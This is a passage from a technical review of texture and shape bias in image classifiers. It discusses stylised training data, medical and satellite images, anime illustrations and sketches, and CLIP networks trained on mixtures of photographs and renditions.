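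With stylised frames alone, the network labelled 27.6% of pavement pixels in Cityscapes as road. With the full method, this fell to 19.6%. The network also correctly labelled 71% of pavement pixels, up from 54%, and 70% of bus pixels, up from 40%.

These gains may not come entirely from texture. Original frames also restore natural colours, lighting and fine edges, any of which could help the network separate a pavement from a road. The penalties are better evidence that texture matters because they target texture statistics. When Kim and colleagues applied the same penalties to complete feature maps instead, the Cityscapes score was 45.7%, about 2 points lower. But texture statistics also capture colour, and the estimated share of the network's final features devoted to texture rose only from 19.1% to 20.1%.

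In some fields, surface cues such as colour and texture may be most of the evidence. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images. The medical networks depended heavily on colour. Converting the images to greyscale greatly reduced accuracy on most of the five medical sets, though not on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. Weakening texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells, but little on images of skin or retinas. The satellite networks relied on both colour and texture.

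AdaIN replaces colour and texture, so stylising an image of stained tissue could remove the sign of disease that the label describes. Burgert and colleagues did not train on stylised medical images, so this is a prediction. They cite Lucieri and colleagues, who warn that pushing networks towards shape may be counterproductive in diagnosing skin lesions.

### Illustrations as naturally stylised data

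Stylisation is meant to make surface detail useless to a network, and artists already remove much of that detail. In *Danbooru2021*, which describes a collection of 4.9 million tagged anime images, Gwern argues that illustrations rely more on lines than on texture and leave out details that a classifier could easily use. A network might identify a photographed leopard by its yellow and black dots, but this would be harder with a line drawing. Gwern presents this mainly as a reason to test classifiers on illustrations. The idea that training on illustrations would teach a network to use shape in photographs is a further hypothesis.

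Illustrations also differ from stylised photographs in that their texture, though simpler, still predicts the class. Applying the style of a random painting to a photograph breaks the link between texture and class, but an illustrator who colours a leopard will probably still make it yellow with dark spots. Gwern notes that artists often fill areas with standard repeating patterns, which could become new shortcuts.

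In small experiments, networks trained on drawings transfer poorly to photographs. Li and colleagues' network, trained only on line drawings, did no better than guessing on photographs. Hamscher and colleagues trained a CNN from random weights on fully repainted street scenes, and it kept most of its accuracy on real ones. Repainted photographs evidently share more with ordinary photographs than line drawings do.

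Drawings were more useful when a network trained on them before photographs. On the full ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a different network from 67.9% to 68.8%, though some of the gain may come from 32 extra rounds of training. In object detection with a tenth of the training data, training on drawings first raised average precision from 18.2 to 22.2.

Other methods explicitly teach a network how drawings relate to photographs. *Sketch-a-Classifier* (2018) describes a program that learns from 115 categories how to convert a sketch classifier into a photo classifier, then does the same for new categories. The paper reports that five sketches of a new category give roughly the same accuracy as one photograph. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) reports a shape bias of 46% for a ResNet-18 that learned to match photographs with sketches, compared with 29%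 for the same type of training on photographs alone and 20% for ordinary classification training.

The largest experiment is by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted a collection of web images into photographs, which have fine texture, and "renditions" such as drawings, paintings and graphics, in which texture is flat and simplified. They then trained CLIP networks on controlled mixtures of the two. A network trained on 57 million photographs and no renditions classified 39.7% of test photographs and 17.8% of test renditions correctly. Replacing 16 million of the training photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs to 38.6% and raised accuracy on renditions to 42.1%.

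Training on renditions therefore greatly improved accuracy on other renditions but hardly affected accuracy on photographs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to a fixed number of photographs, accuracy on photographs rose slightly, but the gains soon faded, and adding more photographs helped far more. Renditions seem to teach a network only a little that it can use on photographs.

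Their results also suggest that networks trained on huge captioned collections may do well on drawings partly because they saw millions of them in training, and not only because of the captions or scale that people credit. At least 7.9% of the web collection was renditions. On most of the rendition tests, networks trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of networks trained on an equally large random sample of the collection. Even ImageNet's training set is at least 0.4% renditions, or about 5,000 images, so the networks that Somavarapu and colleagues tested on "unseen" sketches and cartoons had probably already seen a few drawings.
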